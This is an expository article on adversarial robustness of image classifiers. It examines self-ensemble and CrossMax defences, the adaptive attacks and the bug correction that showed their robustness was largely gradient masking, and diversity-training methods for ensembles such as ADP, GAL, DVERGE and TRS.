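In that test, combining the original output with a single random head gave 42.06% accuracy on retinal images under PGD at 0.03. Almalik and colleagues describe SEViT's accuracy with one added head as reasonable, but the original output was wrong on every one of these images. In a two-class task, a majority vote between it and one other head can at best tie, so the 42% must come from how the software breaks ties. Accuracy was 78.64% with two added heads and 79.50% with four.

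SEViT also uses disagreement between its heads to detect attacks. All six heads should predict similar probabilities for an unaltered image. The detector computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of heads, takes the square root of the sum of the squared divergences, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. Almalik and colleagues evaluated the detector by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher value than a random unaltered one (0.5 is chance). For attacks that had fooled the original transformer, the average AUC was 0.93, but it was only 0.76 for FGSM on retinal images.

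An attacker who makes all six heads predict the same wrong class would defeat both the vote and the detector, because the heads would agree again. The attack on vision transformers described earlier, which optimises one perturbation against classifiers at many blocks, is a natural starting point, and Almalik and colleagues cite it as a more powerful attack. A follow-up, *SEDA* (2023), adds distillation and adversarial training to SEViT, which would make the individual heads harder to fool whether or not their errors differ.

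### Noisy copies of the image at four resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined a self-ensemble with a change to the network's input, an idea they took from human vision. The eye constantly makes small involuntary movements, and its resolution falls with distance from the centre of the visual field, so a person sees an object at many positions and levels of blur before deciding what it is.

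Their network receives a similar set of views at once. It shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, then enlarges the copies to the original size and stacks them with the full image, which turns three colour channels into twelve. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. At the coarsest resolution, each value summarises 64 pixels, so a fine pattern of pixel changes mostly disappears from that copy.

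To build the classifier, they started from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its first layer with one that accepts twelve channels. They fine-tuned the whole network on ordinary CIFAR images, froze it and trained a linear probe on each layer. Higher learning rates in fine-tuning could give good accuracy on unaltered images, but only low ones also gave robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, so accuracy on unaltered images was a poor guide to when to stop.

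### How CrossMax combines the heads

CrossMax is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative to averaging, which a single head with an extreme score can dominate. It borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. No bidder can raise the price she pays by bidding more. CrossMax similarly ignores the highest score for each class and uses one further down the list:

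1. From each head's scores, subtract that head's highest score. Its favourite class now has a score of 0 and all the others are negative.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any head gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the heads, or the k-th highest score. The class with the highest result is the prediction.

Suppose two unaffected heads score three classes (5, 2, 0) and (4, 1.5, 0), and an attacker has pushed a third head's scores to (0, 1, 20). The averages are 3, 1.5 and 6.67, so averaging picks class 3, the attacker's choice. The table shows how CrossMax combines the same scores.

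| Head | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sound head | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −0.5, −5 |
| Second sound head | 4, 1.5, 0 | 0, −2.5, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| Hijacked head | 0, 1, 20 | −20, −19, 0 | −20, −16.5, 0 |
| Median | 4, 1.5, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −0.5, −4 |

CrossMax correctly picks class 1, but its lead over class 2 is only 0.5, while the two sound heads had leads of 3 and 2.5. The bottom row shows that a plain median would have resisted the hijacked head with a larger lead and without either subtraction.

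Step 2 shrinks the lead because it leaves each class with a median equal to its median from step 1 minus its highest score from step 1. CrossMax therefore ranks a class higher when the heads give it consistent scores, even if those scores are low. The lead of 0.5 in the example is the difference between the two sound heads' scores for class 2 and does not depend on how strongly they favour class 1. If both sound heads had given the scores (5, 2, 0), classes 1 and 2 would have tied.

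Step 2 is meant to keep one outlying head from deciding the winner, but it raises the scores only of classes that no head ranks first. If any head ranks a class first, that class's highest score after step 1 is already 0, so step 2 leaves its scores unchanged. Step 2 can therefore correct a wrong prediction only when every head is wrong, for instance when the heads favour different wrong classes and the correct class is a close second in all of them.

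This makes the ablation surprising. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ten separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, combined them with a median and attacked the combination at 4/255, trying every order of the two subtractions:

| Subtractions before the median | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| By predictor only (step 1) | 4% |
| By class only (step 2) | 0% |
| By predictor, then by class (CrossMax) | 22% |
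| By class, then by predictor | 0% |

If the attack always found an adversarial example where one exists, the 18 points that step 2 adds could only come from attacked images that CrossMax classifies correctly and all ten networks get wrong. That is possible, but step 2 may instead mask gradients, causing the attack to miss adversarial examples that exist.

The algorithm gives some reason to suspect this. As long as most of the heads rank the correct class first, that class's score is exactly 0 and has no gradient, so the attacker can make progress only by raising a wrong class's score. In the worked example, class 2's score after step 2 is its score in the first sound head minus its score in the second. Following the gradient therefore raises class 2's score in the first head but lowers it in the second, which was closer to choosing class 2. The attacker needs to raise it in both heads to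 fool them both.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compute attacks against a simpler combination, such as the plain average, and then test CrossMax on the resulting inputs. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, as the next section describes.

For the self-ensemble, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with the k-th highest score, because early heads are less accurate and a median would give them too much influence. According to Zhang and colleagues, the released code uses k = 3. This protects against one or two hijacked heads but not more, because any class that three heads rank first gets the highest possible score of 0. With six or more heads, the correct class and a wrong class can both reach 0, and the prediction then depends on how the software breaks the tie.

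They repeated the ablation on a self-ensemble for CIFAR-100 that had also had some adversarial training. Here they compared the second-highest score with a plain average in the last step:

| Subtractions | Second-highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| By predictor only | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| By class only | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| By predictor, then by class | 57.81% | 39.06% |
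| By class, then by predictor | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Robustness did not collapse when the average replaced the k-th highest score, which they take as a sign that CrossMax doesn't mask gradients by accident. But all the variants use the same noisy inputs, so the comparison can't rule out masking by the noise.

The first two entries in the last column also show how imprecise these figures are. Subtracting a head's highest score from all of its scores lowers every class's average equally, so the prediction does not change. The two entries therefore describe the same classifier, yet they differ by 7.8 points. The difference must come from chance, in the noise, the attack or the choice of images. CrossMax's advantage over step 1 alone is not much larger, at 10.9 points. All the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/64, so the sample may have been as small as 64 images.

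### What each part of the defence contributed

Combining the layers' predictions gave only modest protection without the noisy copies at several resolutions. CrossMax kept the robust accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-152 above zero up to about 5/255, compared with about 3/255 for the last layer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested a vision transformer the same way. At the usual limit of 8/255, combining the layers of an ordinary network left essentially no robust accuracy.

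With the new inputs, the results at 8/255 were very different. The table shows their figures without adversarial training. The backbone is the fine-tuned network alone. "Three checkpoints" combines copies of this network saved in the last three epochs of one training run, and "three self-ensembles" combines self-ensembles from three separate runs. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Test images | No attack | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks |
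|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Backbone | 128 | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| Self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three checkpoints | 128 | 91.06% | 67.97% | 59.38% |
| Three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Backbone | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| Self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three checkpoints | 128 | 66.63% | 47.66% | 37.50% |
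| Three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The headline results of 72% and 48% come from combining the three self-ensembles, so they draw on predictions from different depths and different training runs. A single self-ensemble scored 11.7 points higher than the backbone on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. The same technique added almost nothing at this limit with ordinary inputs, so its contribution depends on the inputs. The figures don't show whether the lower resolutions or the random noise made the difference, which matters because noise can hinder an attacker's search without making the classifier more robust.

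The checkpoint results are a problem for the claim that robustness comes from differences between layers. Checkpoints saved at consecutive epochs of one run have almost the same weights, so their errors should be highly correlated. Yet combining three of them raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26.5 points, more than twice the gain from combining heads at different depths. On CIFAR-100, the two methods gave about the same result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the success of close checkpoints somewhat surprising. If error diversity were the main source of robustness, combining nearly identical networks should have helped least. An effect of CrossMax on the attack itself would explain the result more easily, though the published tests don't establish this.

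Most of the CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. They also trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, to show that the robustness did not come from ImageNet pretraining, and tested its self-ensemble on 1,024 images. The reported accuracy was 64.06% under attack and 76.94% on unaltered images.

### Why the same attack produced two accuracies

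In every row of the results, the reported robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy after the attacks it is supposedly based on. For the CIFAR-10 backbone, it is almost twice as high. This would be impossible with a deterministic classifier. AutoAttack runs its attacks one after the other and stops testing an image as soon as one of them causes a misclassification, so its final accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy after any single attack.

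The likely explanation is that the reported figure comes from classifying the attacked images a second time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy the network would have if someone fed the attacked images back to it. Their network draws new random noise for every prediction, so it may correctly classify an image that it misclassified before. Suppose the network misclassifies an attacked image 60% of the time. AutoAttack counts the attack as a success after one misclassification, but the network still has a 40% chance of classifying the image correctly the next time.

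When the images are reclassified, the network can also correctly classify some that it got wrong before any attack. AutoAttack skips those images, and it returns the original photograph when its search fails, so the second pass tests the network on many unperturbed images.

The lower figure counts an unlucky draw of noise as a successful attack, even if the network would usually classify the image correctly. The higher figure overstates robustness because AutoAttack stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, when the perturbation may only just succeed. A better evaluation would attack every image, search for a perturbation that works under most draws of the noise, and average the accuracy over many predictions.

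Zhang and colleagues used models trained with the released code and ran the original AutoAttack evaluation on 100 images from each dataset. They attacked every image, including those misclassified before the attack, and averaged over ten runs. Accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The high accuracies are therefore reproducible with that attack, although attacks designed for the defence later lowered them much further.

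Whether the defence beat its competitors can depend on which of the two figures is used. At the time, the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench had robust accuracies of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 48.16% would beat the CIFAR-100 record by 5.5 points, but the lower figure of 37.32% falls 5.4 points short. They also tried light adversarial training, with a few epochs of the one-step FGSM attack. The reported accuracies with this training are 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100, which exceed the records by 4.4 and 8.6 points. The accuracies after both attacks are 72.65% and 43.04%, about one point below the CIFAR-10 record and 0.4 points above the CIFAR-100 record.

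The defence would not have qualified for the leaderboard in any case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only classifiers without randomness, because random defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. In May 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list in its software package was still 73.71%, from a very large adversarially trained network. That list had no entries from after 2024, though the website may include newer results. An ordinary undefended network has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on the same list.

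Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in their defence because attacks on it made sense to people. With a large perturbation limit, an attack that turned a pear into an apple drew an edge through the pear so that it looked like two apples. When they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable pictures of that class appeared, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces noise. They propose that a model will also be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful. Many robust models have gradients that people can interpret, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have such gradients and still be easy to fool. The pictures also came from perturbations far larger than 8/255, so they are weak evidence about whether smaller ones can change the prediction without changing what a person sees.

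## What happened when the layer ensemble faced attacks designed for it?

Attacks that targeted the self-ensemble's weak points lowered its robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A programming error invalidated an earlier attempt that had appeared to lower accuracy further.

### The error in the first attack

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr claimed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that their attack cut robust accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. They have since withdrawn both figures because the attack changed images by far more than 8/255.

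The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code clipped every pixel to within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each round started from the previous round's output, so the changes added up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) replicated the code and found that the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

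No classifier can withstand changes of that size. The code could reach a limit of 128/255 in 16 rounds, and at that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The best a classifier can then do is name one class every time, which is right for 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of CIFAR-100 images. The withdrawn accuracies were therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to this defence.

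Fort found the error shortly before a conference in December 2024. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged it two days later. The corrected paper followed on 4 February 2025, with a second evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence independently. To prevent the same error, the corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests the defence on them. Everything attributed to Zhang and colleagues below comes from this corrected version.

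### How the noise misleads an attacker

The defence draws new noise for every prediction, so its gradient changes on every pass. The noise is also large compared with the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give its strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attack's size of 8/255 is about 0.03. The random shifts also mean that a gradient computed for one pixel may apply to a nearby pixel on the next pass.

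PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and noise easily flips that sign. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 1, and each pass adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The gradient from a single pass then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging over 100 passes reduces the standard deviation to 1, and the sign is then right 84% of the time.

This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EoT). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient n times with fresh noise and follows

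(∇L₁ + … + ∇Lₙ) / n

where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th pass. She could also freeze the noise, which would make every gradient exact, but then she might find a perturbation that works only for that one draw.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one pointing towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. With the noise on, the surface was covered in tall spikes. Freezing the noise made it much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained where a search could get stuck. Averaging over many passes also flattened most of the spikes and left only small ones.

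They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. They replaced the network's final layer and retrained it so that every input had a nearby input with a different classification. A sound attack should find all of these, but the original evaluation code passed the test only 60% of the time, so a failed search by that attack was weak evidence of robustness. The test doesn't measure how much the original robust accuracy was overstated, since planted adversarial examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

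### How CrossMax misleads an attacker

The last step of CrossMax takes the k-th highest score for each class, so each class's result comes from only one head at a time. Suppose, ignoring the two subtractions, that five heads give a wrong class the scores −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. With k = 3, the result is −3, and its gradient depends only on the third head. If the attacker raises that head's score to −1.5, the second head's −2 becomes the third-highest score, and the next gradient depends only on the second head. If raising the second head's score lowers the third's, the attacker may go back and forth between them without making progress.

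Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended the head that matters to change as the attacker tries to raise its score, which they describe as a "cat-and-mouse" situation. This makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't necessarily remove any of them, an effect known as gradient masking.

Averaging the heads' scores avoids this problem because every head contributes to the gradient at every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations against this easier target, and then tested them on the real defence. This is legitimate because any image within the perturbation limit that the defence misclassifies is an adversarial example, however the attacker found it.

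Perturbations computed against the average of the heads worked better against the CrossMax ensemble than those computed against it directly. With 500 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the direct attack left 54.0% robust accuracy and the transferred attack left 32.6%. The transfer could have failed, because an attack on an average can succeed by pushing a single head to an extreme score, which CrossMax would ignore. If CrossMax were the source of the robustness, the average would have been easy to fool, but the perturbations would have had little effect on the CrossMax ensemble.

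This also explains why Fort and Lakshminarayanan missed the problem when they checked for masking by replacing the k-th highest score with an average. They attacked each version separately instead of computing perturbations on one version and testing them on the other, which would have revealed it. Jabary found that attacks on the whole ensemble were mostly ineffective, which could have the same cause if those attacks followed gradients through CrossMax.

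### The corrected results

The two attacks in the corrected paper share their main ideas. The first, by Zhang's group, starts with ordinary PGD, transfers from the averaged model and adds EoT. A final stage runs up to 400 more steps, with up to 100 noise draws per step, and switches to Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss.

The second attack, from Schlarmann's group, uses AutoPGD. It also transfers from the averaged model and uses 100 noise draws per step. One variant starts with a perturbation limit of 24/255, then lowers it to 16/255 after 30% of the steps and to 8/255 for the last 40%. This resembles the earlier bug, but it is valid because the finished image is within 8/255 of the original. The wider limit only helps the attacker find a promising direction early.

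The table shows accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs. Each row marked with a plus adds to the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| **First attack:** PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the averaged model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws, new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
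| **Second attack:** AutoPGD with transfer and EoT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + wider limit at the start | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Using only 100 images gives the final figures a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points either way, which is far too small to explain a drop of 51 points on CIFAR-10 or 34 on CIFAR-100. The standard deviations in the paper are smaller, but they reflect only the variation between runs on the same images. Two groups working separately also got results within a few points of each other, so another bug is an unlikely explanation.

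The attack requires 40,000 gradient computations per image, from 400 steps with 100 draws each. This amount of computation doesn't count in the defence's favour, because the perturbation limit restricts only the size of the change to the image. The remaining 10.9% and 13.6% are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower them.

### Which part of the defence had seemed robust?

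The largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from transferring perturbations from the averaged model. On CIFAR-100 the same step took off 12 points, slightly less than the 13 from replacing AutoAttack with a long run of PGD. Adding EoT took off only 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, but part of its effect is counted in the steps before and after it. Many PGD steps already average out some of the noise, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably why plain PGD beat AutoAttack, and the final stage adds more noise draws along with its other changes. In a separate test of the second attack on 32 CIFAR-10 images, they found that using enough draws was crucial but that going beyond 100 brought no consistent benefit.

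The steps therefore show that CrossMax and the noise both masked gradients, but not how much each contributed. An informal test isolates CrossMax better. In the public code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, KellerJordan combined ten separately trained models with CrossMax, without using heads at different depths. The ensemble's accuracy was about 77% when the attack targeted CrossMax directly, and about 2% when the attack was built against an ordinary ensemble of the same models and then transferred. At least in that setting, nearly all the apparent robustness came from masking.

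Neither evaluation isolates the contribution of the intermediate layers. Isolating it would require running the same adaptive attack on the network with noisy inputs but only its final output, and comparing the result with the self-ensemble's. If the network alone kept 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the layers would have added almost nothing. If it kept none, all of the self-ensemble's remaining accuracy would be due to the layers and the way CrossMax combines them.

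The corrected figures set an upper limit on that contribution, because the layers can't add more robust accuracy than the whole defence has. For the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the limit is 10.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original evaluation, a single self-ensemble beat its backbone by 11.7 and 21.3 points. Those were different trained models, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain on CIFAR-100 was an artefact of the original attack.

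It is harder to tell how many heads the successful perturbations fooled. With k = 3, the attacker can either leave fewer than three heads ranking the correct class first, or make three heads agree on a wrong class and hope to win the tie. Both usually require misleading several heads with one perturbation, which the attacker managed on most images. But three neighbouring heads would be enough to force a tie, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's measurements suggest that neighbours are easy to fool together, since attacks on one layer transfer mostly to nearby depths. The ensemble could therefore have misclassified many of these images even though its early heads were correct. The corrected paper doesn't report which heads failed on each image, which would show whether the layers themselves failed together or CrossMax made poor use of their differences.

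### The 54-layer version

In his January 2025 reply, Fort also reported a new, preliminary result. He attacked a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. He described this model as significantly stronger than the one Zhang's group had attacked, which came from a public notebook intended as a quick demonstration.

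Fort was comparing his result with the withdrawn figure, which was close to zero. The difference from the corrected 13.6% is much smaller, and it may be because the 54-layer model is more robust or because Fort's attack was weaker. His note doesn't give the number of test images, steps or noise draws, or say whether he replaced CrossMax with an average. If he didn't, his attack would have faced the same masking as the original evaluation.

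The earlier AutoAttack results don't show an obvious gap in strength either. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's published CIFAR-100 self-ensemble was about as accurate as the model trained with the released code, both on unaltered images and under attack. The evaluations differ in their details, but a significantly stronger model should probably have scored higher. More heads don't necessarily help CrossMax. Fort doesn't state the value of k, but if it stayed at 3, an attacker could still force a tie by making only three heads rank a wrong class first, and would have 54 heads to choose from.

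The corrected paper doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues tested the released code rather than the 54-layer version because the stronger models and their training code weren't public. No independent group appears to have published an attack on the 54-layer version since.

Even if Fort's figure is right, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only somewhat above 20%, less than half of the roughly 48% originally claimed, which had seemed to set a record.

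### Do successful attacks change what people see?

Fort also argued that some of these attacks shouldn't count as failures of the classifier. Robustness benchmarks rest on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows. If an attack makes a house look like a road to people as well, the classifier is arguably right to answer "road".

Fort's evidence came from a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, where he showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images and a short list of classes. The audience overwhelmingly mistook the image of a house for a road and the image of the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort writes that successful attacks on the model often mislead people in this way, but he gives no count.

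Two images can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The multiple-choice format may also have increased agreement with the attack's label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports an experiment in which people actively rejected the machine's label for only 3 of 48 adversarial images when the alternative was a random label. Those attacks had been designed without regard to human vision, so agreement on a short list doesn't prove that an attack has changed what people would spontaneously see. CIFAR images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise before any attack. In the note, Fort doesn't mention showing the original images to a similar audience with the same options.

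*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used a better control, a flipped copy of the adversarial perturbation. People briefly saw each image either unaltered, with the adversarial perturbation, or with the flipped copy. Most made more mistakes with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one, although both changed the image by the same amount. So perturbations made for machines can affect human perception, at least when people see the image only briefly.

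The best estimate of how often this happens at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They took the adversarially trained network that held the CIFAR-10 record and collected the 2,629 test images it misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify each one. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence.

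By this standard, 727 of the images (28%) no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attacks themselves caused many of the human errors. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate, but the results support Fort's general point far better than the lecture does.

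Another experiment found the effect to be less common. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered handwritten digits to try to change what people saw without changing the model's prediction. Under an L-infinity limit, people agreed that the digit had changed in only 14 cases and that it hadn't in 74. The paper also shows that a classifier shouldn't ignore every small change, because an image that people now read as a different digit should get a different label.

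Bartoldson and colleagues propose that the benchmark exclude images that no longer show their original class, which made up 28% of the misclassified images in their study. If the same share applied to the self-ensemble, excluding them would raise its robust accuracy from 10.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-10, and from 13.6% to about 18% on CIFAR-100. A more generous rule would also count the classifier as correct whenever it makes the same mistake as most people. This would give about 24% on CIFAR-10, still far below the 61.8% measured with AutoAttack.

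Bartoldson and colleagues studied attacks on a different kind of network, so the share of such images could be higher or lower for the self-ensemble. Zhang and colleagues looked at some of the images from their own attack and found that some changes were easy to interpret, such as a cat that became more like a dog, while others made no apparent sense. They didn't test what people saw or count the two kinds, so they only partly answer Fort's claim. They do give a precedent for a model with meaningful-looking attacks and little robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence based on reconstructing images from incomplete pixels, also had interpretable gradients, but adaptive attacks showed that its robustness was modest.

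Any correction for human perception would also have to apply to competing defences. This correction raises the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the self-ensemble would still be far behind on CIFAR-10.

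## What do ensembles of separate networks show about diversity training?

Researchers have tested diversity training longest on ensembles of separate networks, whose members share no layers. Diversity should be easier to achieve there than in a self-ensemble, because training can change every layer of each member to make it differ from the others. Papers on the four main methods all reported large gains in robustness, but most of those gains later disappeared under stronger attacks.

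These papers measure perturbations on a scale from 0 to 1, where the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about 0.031. Many of their results are for limits of 0.01 or 0.02, so an ensemble can do well at those limits and still fail at the usual one.

### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

Training networks to make different mistakes on ordinary images can greatly reduce their accuracy, because accurate networks make few mistakes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which trains the members of an ensemble to disagree only about which wrong classes are the most likely alternatives to the correct one.

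For each member, take the predicted probabilities, delete the one for the correct class and rescale the rest into a vector of length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix M, the diversity of the ensemble on that image is

D = det(MᵀM)

For two members whose vectors have cosine c, this equals 1 − c². It is 1 if all the vectors are orthogonal and 0 if any two are identical. The training loss is

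(sum of the members' cross-entropies) − α · H(F) − β · log D

where F is the average prediction and H is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term. Each member would simply give the correct class a probability of 1, leaving nothing to distribute among the wrong classes.

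With both terms, the best solution divides the wrong classes among the networks. With three networks and ten classes, each network spreads its remaining probability over three wrong classes to which the other two give no probability. NEO-KD's orthogonal labels impose the same pattern on exits. NEO-KD assigns the classes at random, whereas ADP lets the assignment vary from image to image.

Pang and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The middle column shows training with the entropy term alone.

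| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, strongest setting | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

About four fifths of the gain under PGD came from the entropy term, which does not directly reward differences between members. Pang and colleagues found that this term still increases diversity, because it lets members distribute the wrong-class probabilities differently. But the term also works much like label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, so the gain under PGD may have little to do with diversity. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, nearly all of the gain came from the diversity term.

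The PGD attack was also short, with ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, from a random starting point. A pixel that started at the lower edge of its range could therefore get only as far as the middle. If the starting points are uniform and the gradient never changes sign, pixels end up, on average, at three quarters of the allowed change.

ADP was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented in 2020. *Beware the Black-Box*, from the same year, tested ADP with an attack that trains its own substitute model. The paper's stated reason for choosing ADP is that attacks computed on a substitute should fail if ADP prevents transfer.

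### GAL: gradients that point in different directions

ADP changes what the members predict on unaltered images, which only indirectly affects how an attack moves them. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised alignment between the members' input gradients instead, so that training pushes the gradients apart. Their loss for an ensemble of N members is

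(1/N) · (L₁ + … + L_N) + λ · log Σ exp(cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b))

where the sum in the last term runs over all pairs of members. The last term is the gradient alignment loss, or GAL. It is a smooth substitute for the highest cosine between any two members, which would be slow to minimise directly. They also had to replace the usual activation function, ReLU, with a leaky version. ReLU sets many gradient entries to zero, and the penalty then gives little indication of how to change the network.

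The substitute is quite loose, because cosines vary only between −1 and 1. Five members form ten pairs. If all their gradients are orthogonal, GAL is log 10, or 2.30. If two members are identical and the other nine pairs remain orthogonal, GAL rises only to 2.46, although the highest cosine rises from 0 to 1. Training can therefore leave one pair closely aligned with only a small increase in GAL.

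Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against black-box attacks. They computed attacks on a separately trained ensemble with the same architecture and tested them on the target. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03, diversity training raised accuracy against an iterative attack with momentum from 10.2% to 50.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a limit of 0.09, accuracy under the same attack was only 11.7%. None of these attacks used the target's own gradients, so the results don't show how well the ensemble would withstand a joint attack.

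### DVERGE: different fragile features

DVERGE starts from the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can create or remove. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn many of the same patterns, so the same attack fools them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each member to resist the patterns that fool the others:

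1. Take a training image xₛ with label yₛ and an unrelated image x.
2. Search near xₛ for an image x′ⱼ that gives almost the same activations as x at one layer of member j. The search minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖² over images z within the perturbation limit around xₛ.
3. Train every other member to classify x′ⱼ as yₛ.
4. Repeat this for each member j, choosing a new layer at random in every pass through the training data.

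The altered image still looks like xₛ, but member j is likely to classify it as x. The loss for member i is the sum of its cross-entropies on the images made against the other members:

Σ ℓ(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ), over all j ≠ i

This resembles adversarial training, but the adversarial examples come from other members. A member can therefore lower the loss by relying on different fragile patterns, without becoming robust itself. Yang and colleagues wanted this, because fragile patterns also help a network classify ordinary images.

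In a DVERGE ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% of the successful attacks transferred between two of the three members, a kind of failure that its loose penalty allows. Yang and colleagues used PGD with 50 steps and five random starts, on 1,000 test images that all the members classified correctly before the attack.

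DVERGE was also more robust than ADP and GAL when the attacker targeted the whole ensemble, and adding members improved its robustness. But Yang and colleagues describe its white-box robustness as "still quite low". They expected this because the method makes the members' weaknesses differ without removing them.

### TRS: different gradients and smaller ones

TRS adds smoothness to GAL's idea because, as its theorems show, orthogonal gradients alone do not prevent transfer. For a pair of members F and G, it penalises

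λ₁ · |cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ₂ · max(‖∇L_F(z)‖ + ‖∇L_G(z)‖)

where the maximum is over images z close to the training image. It averages this over all pairs and adds it to the classification loss. The absolute value makes orthogonal gradients the target, whereas GAL rewards opposing ones. The second part limits how large the gradients can become anywhere nearby.

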